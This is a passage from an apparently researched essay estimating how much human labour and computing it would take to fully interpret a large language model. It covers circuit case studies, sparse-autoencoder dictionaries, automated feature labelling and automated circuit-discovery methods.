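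The estimate of a day per circuit also comes from easy circuits. The team chose the three because they seemed simple, and even these are not fully explained. The six channels in the bracket explanation have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and parts that the explanation leaves out have another 1,217. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao writes that the circuits are often simple enough to understand fully in a day, but that neurons picked at random from the whole model are much less readable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) is more encouraging. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models make sense individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

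### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

Even small networks can be hard to explain. *AlgZoo*, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one that ARC seriously tried to understand has 432, and it did not succeed.

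Both networks read a short list of numbers and have to find the position of the second-largest. The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 percent of the time. ARC worked out what five of the neurons do. Some track the largest number so far, and others track what the largest would be if one particular number were left out. If the number left out is the largest, the largest of the rest is the second-largest overall. ARC's researchers used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99 percent of the time. Most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have denser connections, and the researchers couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the hand-built one.

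ARC doesn't count this as an explanation, though many researchers would call it substantial progress. Under ARC's much stricter standard, an explanation has to predict the network's accuracy by reasoning from the weights, without running the network on examples and counting mistakes. For full understanding, ARC also adds up, in bits, everything surprising that the explanation relies on or leaves unexplained. The total should be no larger than the amount of selection that training applied to the network.

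ARC's smallest worked example is a network with 10 parameters that compares two numbers and makes about one mistake in 13,000. ARC's researchers checked the signs and sizes of its weights (14 bits), made four comparisons (4 bits) and found two pairs of quantities that match to within one part in 2,048 (about 22 bits). From these 40 bits, they could calculate the error rate almost exactly. They did this by going through every case, but the number of cases grows exponentially as networks get deeper, so this approach fails on the 432-parameter network.

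ARC doesn't say how many hours the work took, but it names six researchers who contributed and has studied this family of networks far longer than the other families it works on. Readers also worked on the problem after publication. One of them, Keane, sorted the neurons into groups such as "comparators" and "wave neurons", but wrote that there was definitely more going on than he understood.

A short explanation may not always exist. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* describes a contest in which Stephen Casper trained two networks on secret labelling rules and asked people to recover them. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn worked on both networks during a hackathon. They recovered one network's rule and made a strong case that recovering the other's wasn't feasible, which Casper accepted as a qualified solution.

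### Why an average would mislead

| Model and mechanism | People and time | Standard of proof | Still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1: curve detectors (Cammarata and colleagues) | Six authors; perhaps 1–3 person-years | Handmade network responds like the original | Curve detectors that single neurons don't reveal |
| Chinchilla: choosing an answer letter (Lieberum and colleagues) | Seven authors, "many months"; perhaps 1–2 person-years | Copying 45 parts between questions mostly carries the answer over | Earlier parts of the circuit, MLP neurons, unusual labels |
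| Claude 3.5 Haiku: one output on one prompt (Anthropic) | A few hours, plus failed attempts and tool-building | Changing features has the predicted effect | Why heads attend where they do; error nodes |
| Weight-sparse transformers: three Python tasks (Gao and colleagues) | About one day per circuit | Circuit works with everything else at its average; new failures predicted | 17 other tasks, and most of what the same parts do elsewhere |
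| AlgZoo: second-largest number, 432 parameters (ARC) | Several researchers, time not stated; unfinished | Predict accuracy from the weights alone | 11 of 16 neurons |

These figures measure the time spent on different things, since a row can cover a graph of one prompt, a circuit for one task or an entire network. The standard of proof also varies, and it matters just as much. ARC could have claimed to have explained a good part of its 432-parameter network if it had used the standard that Cammarata and colleagues applied to the curve circuit. Gao and colleagues would surely need more than a day per circuit to meet ARC's standard. They say that full confidence in their circuits would require some form of causal scrubbing, the swapping test that Gao says no current method passes.

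Researchers' choice of cases probably makes the time estimates too low. Gao and colleagues picked three tasks from a set designed to be simple. Lieberum and colleagues chose a skill with a clear algorithm and tested it on six subjects in which Chinchilla did especially well. None of these teams drew mechanisms at random and timed how long each took to explain, so the time needed for a typical one is unknown. The figure of one day also comes from models that researchers used a lot of compute to make readable, and an ordinary model would probably take longer.

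The number of parameters is not a reliable measure of how hard a mechanism is to explain. Researchers have rebuilt a curve circuit with 50,000 parameters but have not yet fully explained a network with 432. The curve circuit has a symmetry that reduces the work, while in the 432-parameter network researchers can read only the neurons with few connections. They usually learn whether a mechanism has this kind of structure only after they start working on it.

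## How much human labour would the whole model take?

Chris Olah is apparently the only researcher who has put a headcount on studying a whole large model, and only in passing. In a 2021 interview for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin asked him how circuit research could keep up with the growth of neural networks, and Olah agreed that this was the main weakness of his approach. The curve circuit had 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. A model with 200 billion parameters is four million times as large as the curve circuit.

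### Why the gap might shrink

Olah said that simply doing more circuit research wasn't the option he would bet on most, but that it was more plausible than people might think. One reason he gave was that features often become clearer as models get stronger. A weak model may lack the capacity to form the right concepts and instead mix several together, which makes it hard to study. He cited Jacob Hilton, who trained models on increasingly diverse data and found that their features became easier to interpret.

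Language models are less tidy than this suggests. Olah said in his 2023 talk that transformers have a lot more superposition than vision models. Amodei recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that when Anthropic looked inside its first language models, a few neurons made sense immediately, but the vast majority were jumbles of unrelated words and concepts. Larger language models may still have crisper features than smaller ones, but researchers have to extract those features to benefit from them.

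Olah's other reason was that networks contain recurring patterns, which he calls motifs, a term from systems biology. A simple one is the union, in which a neuron responds to either of two cases, such as a dog's head facing left or right. Recognising a union doesn't save much work, but recognising symmetry made the explanation of the curve circuit about 50 times simpler.

He also hoped to find structure on a larger scale. Some clusters of neurons do similar jobs, and some regions of a network have weights with a systematic pattern, which reminded him of tissues in the body. Just as a doctor treating a heart problem doesn't have to examine the foot, a researcher who worries that a model is manipulative could find the region that handles social reasoning and study only that. This could save an enormous amount of labour, but only because most of the model would stay unexplained, so it would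 help much more with checking for particular dangers than with explaining the whole model.

### A thousand auditors

When Wiblin asked what else might help, Olah suggested using more people. He said it didn't seem entirely crazy to have 1,000 people systematically audit neural networks if society came to depend on them in high-stakes settings. Wiblin asked why not 10,000, or even 100,000. Olah agreed and pointed to the number of people who work on internet security.

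He didn't say how long the 1,000 people would need or what they would have to produce. Elsewhere in the interview he described several degrees of success, from understanding absolutely everything in a model, to understanding one slice of it, such as whether it is being manipulative, to catching some of its problems some of the time. An audit could be useful without explaining the whole model, so his figure isn't an estimate of the labour a full explanation would take.

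Olah remarked that any interesting network is probably harder to reverse-engineer than the Linux kernel, which gives at most a lower bound on the labour required. He made the comparison to show that interpretability might be very hard but still feasible, just as biologists don't take the difficulty of understanding cells as proof that it can't be done.

Nobody seems to have published a bottom-up estimate, which would count the parts of a frontier model and add up the time needed to reverse-engineer each one. A search found no other headcounts, budgets or totals in person-years.

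### Multiplying parts by hours

A crude estimate of this kind needs only one line:

labour in hours = N × h × (1 + v) / m

N is the number of parts, and h is the number of hours it takes to explain one. v is the extra time for checking, as a share of h, so v = 1 means checking takes as long as explaining. m is the number of parts one explanation covers because they repeat a pattern. Dividing the result by 1,800 gives person-years. The figures that follow are illustrative arithmetic, not forecasts.

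Suppose the parts are 34 million features, the number in Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model from 2024. Suppose also that researchers spend half an hour on each, enough to read some texts that activate it and write a careful description, and do no further checking. If each feature needs its own explanation, the work would take 17 million hours, or about 9,400 person-years. Olah's 1,000 people would need 9.4 years.

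If every explanation covered 50 features, as symmetry allowed in the curve circuit, the total would fall to about 190 person-years, or about ten weeks of work for a thousand people.

The total can also be far larger. Amodei writes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If each took four hours, roughly the time Anthropic's researchers spend on an attribution graph for one short prompt, the work would take about 2.2 million person-years, or about 2,200 years for a thousand people.

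At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, the work would cost about $38 million with the 50-fold saving and $1.9 billion without it. The version with a billion features would cost $440 billion. A large AI company could afford either of the two smaller sums if it could hire enough people.

### Which assumption matters most

The table starts from the case of 9,400 person-years and changes one input at a time.

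| Input | Range | Person-years | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per feature (h) | 2 minutes to 8 hours | 630 to 151,000 | 240 |
| Features per explanation (m) | 50 to 1 | 190 to 9,400 | 50 |
| Number of features (N) | 34 million to 1 billion | 9,400 to 278,000 | 29 |
| Checking (v) | 0 to 2.3 | 9,400 to 31,000 | 3.3 |

The time per feature, h, makes the most difference, and it depends mostly on how good an explanation has to be. Two minutes is enough for a quick label. Gao and colleagues spent about eight hours on an easy circuit in a model that they had trained to be readable. Other parts of a model could take longer, since a whole paper on head 10.7 of GPT-2 small still left almost a quarter of the head's effect unexplained.

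The 50-fold saving from repetition is probably too hopeful as an average. If it applied to half of the features and the rest had to be explained one by one, the total would be about 4,800 person-years, a saving of just under half. If it applied to 90 percent of them, the total would still be about 1,100 person-years, mostly for the features without a pattern. Someone would also have to confirm that the supposed copies are copies. At one minute per feature, this would take about 315 person-years, more than the 190 for the explanations themselves.

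Checking seems to take little time in the table because the range assumes a single, simple test. Kissane and colleagues, for example, checked one feature by examining 68 passages by hand. At a minute each, that takes 68 minutes, about 2.3 times the half hour for the explanation, which is the figure in the table.

However, an explanation can pass one test and still be wrong. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gave an example from David Bau's research group. The group altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model gave train directions to Rome, which suggested that the researchers had found the stored fact and changed it. But when a user mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model also answered "Rome". The change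 had apparently drowned out the old fact without removing it. Nanda concluded that several explanations often fit the same results, so researchers easily become too confident in one of them.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats a model as a list of separate parts, but a complete account also has to explain how they interact. Among 34 million features there are about 580 trillion pairs. If only one pair in a million mattered, there would be 580 million connections to explain, or 17 for every feature. Explaining them at half an hour each would take another 160,000 person-years. The real figure could be much lower, because software can calculate the strength of many connections and many probably follow shared patterns.

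Another approach is to count circuits instead of features. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits that interact in complex ways, and says that Anthropic has found only a small number by hand. If there were three million circuits and each took one eight-hour day, as an easy one does, the work would take about 13,000 person-years. That is close to the 9,400 person-years for labelling features, but it still omits the interactions between circuits.

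These parts also depend on one another, so a thousand people couldn't take 34,000 features each and work alone. To trust Olah's explanation of the car detector in InceptionV1, for example, a researcher has to know that the window detector really detects windows, and then check the neurons it is built from, if necessary all the way back to the input. A mistake in an early layer can undermine many explanations of later ones.

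Researchers would also have to find the parts they have missed. If Amodei is right about a billion concepts, a dictionary of 34 million contains about 3 percent of them, and the missing ones may not resemble those already on the list. Olah said he wouldn't have guessed in a hundred years that about 5 percent of the last layer of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, dealt with geography. Even small gaps matter. Wiblin suggested to Nanda that if researchers understood 90 percent of a model, any deception could be in the other 10 percent.

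Some of the obstacles are conceptual, and hiring more people may not remove them. A thousand people can't compile a full list of features without agreeing on what a feature is. In the 2021 interview, Olah called interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", an idea he credited to Tom McGrath, meaning that researchers didn't yet agree on which questions are important or how to tell whether an answer is valid. *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* (2025) still describes many problems the field has to solve before it can deliver many of the benefits people hope for.

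Olah accepts that neuroscience gives some reason for pessimism, because its research community is orders of magnitude larger than the one studying circuits and is still far from understanding the brain. But he replies that interpretability researchers have much better access to what they study. They can record every neuron on any input, and they already have every connection and its weight. That should make each hour of their work more productive, though better data doesn't by itself define what a feature is.

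A project that started too early might have to repeat some of its work. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Tom Henighan compares current ideas about superposition to the old theory that heat is an invisible substance called caloric. Caloric doesn't exist, but the theory accounted for many of the measurements available at the time, and Sadi Carnot used it to work out principles of heat engines that are still valid. Henighan thinks that the ideas about superposition could be similarly useful even if they turn out to be wrong. A catalogue of 34 million features might keep some of its value after a change of theory, but the formula has no term for the work that people would have to redo.

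### How many people do this work now?

There is no reliable count of the people working on mechanistic interpretability. In April 2024, Anthropic estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in the field, 17 of them on its own team. In his July 2025 interview, Nanda said that the field had fairly recently grown to a couple of hundred people. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a 2025 review of AI safety research, estimates that 100 to 200 full-time equivalents work in that area. Arb Research, which produced the review, warns that it spent only about two hours on each entry, used only public information and isn't expert in most of the subjects. These counts probably cover different groups of people, so they are a poor guide to how fast the field is growing. Nobody seems to have published a count for 2026.

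A workforce of 100 to 200 people would take 47 to 94 years to do 9,400 person-years of work. With the full 50-fold saving, they could finish in one or two years. If there were a billion features and each took four hours, they would need at least 11,000 years.

Many of these people aren't trying to explain a whole model, though. Nanda once hoped the field would fully reverse-engineer AI models, but now sees interpretability as one useful safety tool among several. The 2025 review has a separate entry, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), for researchers who apply lightweight tools to specific safety problems instead of seeking a complete explanation. Even the publications listed under reverse engineering are mostly new methods, benchmarks and studies of single abilities, such as addition. Probably almost no one is now working through a frontier model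 part by part to explain all of it.

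## How much computing would it take to find and label every feature?

The estimate of 9,400 person-years assumed that 34 million features had already been found and that people would describe each one. In practice, software finds the features by training a sparse autoencoder, and a language model usually writes the descriptions, so both steps use computing instead of labour. The computing needed for labelling grows in proportion to the number of features, but the computing needed to find them grows faster.

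### Training a dictionary

Researchers first run the model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one place, such as the residual stream after layer 12. Each token gives them one list of numbers (2,304 of them in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google). They shuffle these lists and train the autoencoder on them in batches. For each list x, the autoencoder computes feature values f and then a reconstruction x′:

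f = σ(E x + e),  x′ = D f + c

E has one row and D has one column for each feature, e and c are offsets, and σ sets low values to zero. Training adjusts all of these so that x′ is close to x while only a few features are active at once. After training, each column of D is the direction of one feature.

An autoencoder with n features and d numbers per activation therefore has about 2nd parameters. Training a network takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so for T tokens:

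operations ≈ 12 × n × d × T

Each layer needs its own dictionary, which multiplies the total by the number of layers. Efficient software can skip most of the work for inactive features. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) notes that computing the feature values then takes up most of the remaining computation, which would bring the 12 down towards 2.

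A larger dictionary also needs more text. In experiments on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to finish training grew as about n to the power 0.65, where n is the number of features, so doubling n would roughly triple the computing required. They add that this trend can't continue indefinitely, because the amount of text per feature would keep shrinking. If a feature has to occur a fixed number of times before the autoencoder learns it, the text must grow in proportion to n, and doubling n quadruples the computing.

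### What the dictionaries of 2024 found

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that, for modest dictionaries and small language models, the method used orders of magnitude less computing than training the original models. The paper also mentions the hope of one day listing all of a model's features to guarantee that it won't behave dangerously, but that would take far more computing.

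Anthropic's dictionary of 34 million features covers only the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained it and two smaller ones, of about one million and four million features, for *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). They don't give the model's size or the computing they used. About 65 percent of the entries in the largest dictionary were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves about 12 million working features, which lowers the labour estimate from 9,400 to about 3,300 person-years.

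The dictionary is also far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often it appears in text. Templeton and colleagues infer that a concept found once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features. The model may still represent a concept that lacks its own feature by combining broader ones. Features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", for example, would together pick out New York City.

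Larger dictionaries also split concepts that smaller ones already contain. One San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. This makes it hard to tell when a list of features is complete, because a longer list may contain new concepts, finer divisions of old ones, or both.

Templeton and colleagues think they are quite likely orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, even in the one layer they studied. They say that finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing than training the model did, which they call untenable without more efficient methods. Anthropic put it more strongly in its public announcement, writing that the computing would "vastly exceed" that used in training.

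OpenAI published a dictionary for GPT-4 a couple of weeks later. It has 16 million features, only 7 percent of them dead, and covers one layer five-sixths of the way through the model. Gao and colleagues trained it on 40 billion tokens and would have trained it longer with more computing power.

They also tested how much of GPT-4 the dictionary preserves, by replacing that layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The altered model predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth as much computing as GPT-4. The same dictionary scores 98.2 percent on a more common measure, which compares the reconstruction with deleting the layer's activations. Deleting them damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) says that fully mapping a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features.

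### Covering every layer

Google DeepMind tried to cover whole models instead of single layers. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 dictionaries, including some for every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. The total is more than 2,000 if different settings for the same dictionary count separately. Together, the 400 have over 30 million features, though many probably overlap.

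This took more than 20 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. Google DeepMind (2024) also puts it at about 15 percent of the computing used to train Gemma 2 9B. So training dictionaries for every layer of a small model can take much less computing than training the model itself, if the dictionaries are small. Most of Google DeepMind's have between 16,000 and 131,000 features. The team trained dictionaries with a million features for only three layers of each of the two smaller models. By the formula above, each of those took 256 times as much computing as one with 16,000 features, because it has 64 times as many features and was trained on four times as much text.

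Storage was a problem too. Activations from one place in Gemma 2 9B took up about 100 tebibytes for 8 billion tokens, and the whole project saved about 20 pebibytes (a pebibyte is 1,024 tebibytes). Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping the data for 10 to 100 days was at least ten times cheaper than running the model again to recreate it.

The successor, Gemma Scope 2, came out in December 2025. According to the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025), it covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters in total, up from hundreds of billions in the first release. The dictionaries are still modest in size, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends those with 262,000 features for most purposes.

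Gemma Scope 2 also includes tools that span several layers, and these can take much more computing. A cross-layer transcoder, the kind of tool Goodfire used on GPT-2 small, needs a separate set of output weights from each layer to itself and to every later layer. A 12-layer model needs 78 sets, while a 60-layer model needs 1,830, more than 23 times as many for five times the layers. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google designed special software for sparse calculations so that the work would grow only in proportion to the number of layers.

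Small dictionaries now take little computing to train. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports training one for a language model in about 24 hours on a single A100, a data-centre chip. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes dictionaries of up to 524,000 features for Gemma 2 2B, trained on at most 500 million tokens. Gemma Scope used 8 billion tokens for dictionaries of the same size. A similar reduction would matter a great deal for a frontier model if quality didn't suffer, but Gemma 2 2B is tiny by comparison. Nobody seems to have published how much computing it takes to train a dictionary for a frontier model of 2025 or 2026.

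### A billion features in each layer

The formula can give a rough estimate of what such a project would involve, using assumed round numbers. Suppose a model has 60 layers and 10,000 numbers in each activation, and researchers want a billion features per layer, the rarest of which occur once in a billion tokens. If each feature has to appear 1,000 times in the autoencoder's training text, that text must be a trillion tokens long.

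A dictionary for one layer would then take 12 × 10⁹ × 10⁴ × 10¹², or about 1.2 × 10²⁶, operations. Training a model with 52 billion active parameters, as Mistral Large 4 has, on an assumed 20 trillion tokens would take about 6.2 × 10²⁴. One layer's dictionary would therefore need about 19 times as much computing as training the model, and dictionaries for all 60 layers more than 1,100 times as much. Even if efficient software cut the 12 in the formula to 2, the total would still be about 190 times the computing needed for training. Anthropic's 2024 judgement therefore looks right for any project on this scale.

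If a chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the computing would cost between $28 million and $167 million for one layer and between $1.7 billion and $10 billion for all 60, which is large but not absurd. Storing the activations would also take 40 petabytes per layer. With current methods, no company could afford to find a trillion features per layer, the upper end of OpenAI's guess. That would cost a million times as much if the text had to grow in proportion, and almost 90,000 times as much under the slower growth that Gao and colleagues measured.

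The total could be much lower if layers share most of their features and one dictionary could serve several layers. Templeton and colleagues suggest two other ways to reduce it. One is to divide the autoencoder into experts, as in a mixture-of-experts model. The other is to use information about which activations affect the model's output, which might let the autoencoder learn rare features from less text.

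### How a language model labels a neuron

The standard method of automated labelling comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), who used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. One of their neurons, which is active at the end of phrases such as "don't stop" and "can't stop", illustrates the method's three steps.

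GPT-4 first reads passages in which the neuron is active, with the strength of the activation at each token, and writes a short explanation, such as "the word 'stop'". In a separate step, called simulation, GPT-4 receives only this explanation and some passages, and predicts how active the neuron will be at each token. A program then scores the explanation by calculating the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real values, and 0 means they are no help.

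The team labelled all 307,200 of the model's MLP neurons this way. Just over 1,000 of the explanations, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more. A short description is unlikely to fit most neurons because of superposition.

A high score can also be misleading. Gao and colleagues point out that the label "the word 'stop'" scores well for this neuron even though it is too broad. The test passages come mostly from text in which the neuron is very active, so nearly every "stop" in them follows "don't" or "can't".

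In an invented example, three ten-token passages each contain "don't stop" once, and the explanation predicts activity at the right token every time, so it scores 1. If nine passages containing "bus stop" are added, where the neuron is inactive but the explanation predicts activity, the score falls to about 0.48. Larger dictionaries make this problem worse because their features are more specific, so a description that is slightly too broad covers many more wrong cases.

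### Cheaper labels and cheaper checks

Sparse autoencoders gave researchers millions of features to label instead of thousands of neurons. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built an open-source system to label them (*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, 2024). For each feature, the system marks the words that activate it in 40 passages of 32 tokens each, then asks Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to describe the feature from those passages.

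They estimate that writing the descriptions would cost $200 per million features, or 0.02 cents each. That may be somewhat low, because their scoring costs work out to about $0.34 per million tokens, and at that price the example passages alone would cost about $435 per million features.

Checking a description takes much more computing than writing it, because the scoring model has to process many more passages. Paulo and colleagues therefore replaced simulation with simpler tasks. In "detection", the scoring model predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. In "fuzzing", it is given passages with some words marked and predicts whether those words activate the feature. The method that takes the least computing needs only a small model that measures how similar a passage is in meaning to the description.

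The table gives the cost of checking each description on 100 passages. The last column shows how closely the scores agreed with people's ratings of 81 descriptions, where 1 would mean that both ranked the descriptions in the same order.

| Check | Cost per million features | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $36,000 to $187,000 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $6,760 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $5,880 | 0.59 |
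| Similarity of meaning | $500 | 0.32 |

The prices in every row but the last are for Llama 3.1 70B. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger commercial model at the time, fuzzing would have cost $62,000. Fuzzing is at least five times cheaper than simulation and its scores agreed better with people's, so there was little reason to keep using simulation. But even with an agreement of 0.69, a program gives high scores to many descriptions that a person wouldn't rate highly.

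In 2024, Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found another way to reduce the computing needed by training an 8-billion-parameter model specifically to describe neurons. They reported that its descriptions were about as good as a human expert's on automated measures. Other researchers have tried to label features without the example passages. Paulo and colleagues mention a method that inserts a feature into the model being studied and asks that model what the feature means. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) is an attempt to turn a feature's internal representation into words.

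### How accurate the labels are

Paulo and colleagues show the descriptions of eight features, chosen without regard to their scores, that were active in one sentence. The descriptions averaged 79 percent accuracy in detection tests and 71 percent in fuzzing tests, where guessing would give about 50 percent. One good description, "third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence", scored 95 and 88 percent. A poor one, which begins "proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", is so broad that it hardly narrows anything down, and it scored 68 and 56 percent.

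Even the better scores overstate how reliably a description would pick out the feature in ordinary text. The researchers' main tests used equal numbers of passages with and without the feature, but a typical feature is active in fewer than one passage in 10,000. Suppose a description is right 90 percent of the time in both kinds of passage. In a million passages of which 100 activate the feature, it would correctly pick out 90 and wrongly pick out almost 100,000.

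A better model doesn't fix this by itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's descriptions didn't score much higher than Llama's, and both were similar to a person's. The choice of examples mattered more. Given only the passages that activate a feature most strongly, the model wrote precise descriptions that missed the weaker cases, but with passages from the whole range of activation strengths, its descriptions were sometimes too vague to be useful.

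Some features are easier to describe by their effects than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation but has no simple pattern in its inputs. A description based on those inputs scored only 60 percent on detection. To find such features, they turn a feature up, let the model write, and measure whether the text makes a description of the feature's effect seem more likely. Features with poor input-based descriptions did slightly better on this test, so a system that tries both kinds of description would label more of a dictionary than one that uses either alone.

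Gao and colleagues tried a version of the stricter test, in which predicted feature values replace the real ones, at one layer of GPT-2 small. They used simple word patterns instead of English descriptions because patterns take much less computing to check. One pattern was right 97 percent of the time when it predicted that its feature was active, but it caught only 56 percent of the cases where the feature was active. Another was right 6 percent of the time and caught 5 percent of the cases. When the patterns supplied the feature values, the model still predicted text better than a table of word pairs would, but that is a low standard even when only one layer is involved.

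### The price of a billion labels

The cost of labelling is the number of features times the tokens per feature times the price per token. Writing a description takes about 2,000 tokens, including the instructions, while fuzzing takes about 19,800 and detection about 17,200. The total is about 39,000 tokens per feature, or 39 trillion for a billion features.

At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, writing and checking the descriptions would cost $39 million, of which writing them accounts for only $2 million. The total would be about $13 million at the Llama price that Paulo and colleagues used, and about $120 million at their price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If people did the labeling instead and spent half an hour on each feature, it would cost about $56 billion, more than a thousand times the $39 million estimate.

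The system also has to find examples of each feature. In a sample of 10 million tokens, 15 percent of the features in one Gemma 2 9B dictionary were never active. The system needs 40 passages where the feature is active to write a description and another 100 to test it. For a feature that occurs once in a billion tokens, finding these passages means searching about 140 billion tokens. Calculating a billion feature values for each of those tokens would take almost half as much computing as training the Mistral-sized model in the earlier example. At the same chip price, this adds about $4 million per layer, unless researchers save the examples while they train the dictionary.

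Under these assumptions, training a dictionary to find a billion features costs about as much as labelling them. Labelling usually costs more when the dictionary is smaller, but training soon costs far more as the dictionary grows past that size. A large AI company could pay for both at a billion features per layer.

### What the labels leave out

Even a complete set of labels would only identify a model's features without explaining how they work together, as both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged when they released their dictionaries. Anthropic noted that researchers still had to find the circuits its features belong to.

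An example in *Scaling Monosemanticity* shows why labels alone don't reveal a circuit. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. To answer "Sacramento", the model has to get from Bryant to California and then to its capital. The features that mattered most to the answer included ones for Bryant, California, capitals and the Los Angeles Lakers.

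But these were hard to spot among the active features. The Lakers feature was the 70th most active in the sentence, and the California feature was 97th. The researchers turned features off one at a time to find the ten that mattered most to the answer, and only three of those were among the ten most active. They describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts the same method revealed no interesting intermediate steps. Even perfect labels for every feature in the sentence would not have shown which ones the model used, or in what order.

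## Can search algorithms and trained interpreters replace researchers' time?

Researchers found most of the known circuits by hand. Computing power is easier to buy than expertise, so it matters a lot whether computing power alone can improve interpretability.

In AI research, general methods that can use more computing power have tended to beat methods built on human expertise. The computer scientist Richard Sutton called this "the bitter lesson" in 2019. One of his examples was chess, where programs that searched huge numbers of moves beat programs built on human knowledge. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a post from December 2025, appeals to the same lesson. To apply it, someone has to turn "understand this model" into a score that a computer can calculate and improve. The score might be how few connections are needed to preserve a behaviour, how short a program can be and still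 reproduce a network, or how often a trained model answers questions about activations correctly.

### Searching for circuits

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers usually find a circuit. They choose a behaviour, write prompts that produce it and pick a way to measure it. They decide how finely to divide the model, for instance into attention heads and MLPs or into single neurons. Then they run a long series of patching experiments to find the connections that matter, and try to work out what the connected parts do. The ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) algorithm automates the patching experiments.

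ACDC needs pairs of prompts, such as a sentence about a war that began in 1732 and the same sentence with the year changed to 1701. It starts at the model's output and works back towards the input. At each connection, it replaces the signal with the one from the other prompt and measures how much further the predictions move from those of the intact model. If the extra change is below a threshold set by the researcher, ACDC permanently deletes the connection. With a threshold of 0.01, for example, it deletes a connection that adds a change of 0.002.

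On the year-comparison task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, all of which Hanna and colleagues had already found by hand. It did less well on the name task. When the search favored a large lead for the right name, it missed the negative name movers, which reduce that lead. When it measured the change in all the predictions instead, it found the negative name movers only at very small thresholds. Conmy and colleagues also found that the results depended heavily on the choice of measure and of replacement prompts.

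ACDC has to run the model once for every connection it tests, which is slow even for GPT-2 small. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

effect ≈ (e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e

Here e is the signal on the original prompt, e′ is the signal on the other prompt, and L measures performance. The last term is the gradient, which is how fast L changes with the signal. If L rises by 0.5 per unit and the other prompt's signal is 2 units higher, the estimated effect is 1. One backward pass, which developers also use in training, gives the gradients for every connection. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass can therefore replace tens of thousands of runs.

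*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared the two methods on three tasks whose circuits people had already found. Attribution patching recovered the circuits better on two of them, but its individual estimates were poor. In a small model where the researchers could measure the true effects, the estimates accounted for only 27 percent of the variation in them and tended to be about twice the true size. For the worst estimates, the effect levelled off as the signal changed, whereas the formula treats it as growing at its initial rate. The best results came from discarding most connections with attribution patching and then running ACDC on the rest.

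*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares such methods on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Each method ranks a model's connections by importance. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1 percent of connections as a circuit, then the top 0.2 percent, and so on up to all of them. The score is the average gap between the circuits' behaviour and the full model's, so 0 is perfect.

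| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Names, Llama 3.1 8B | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Patching every connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | Too slow | Too slow |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching with averaged gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

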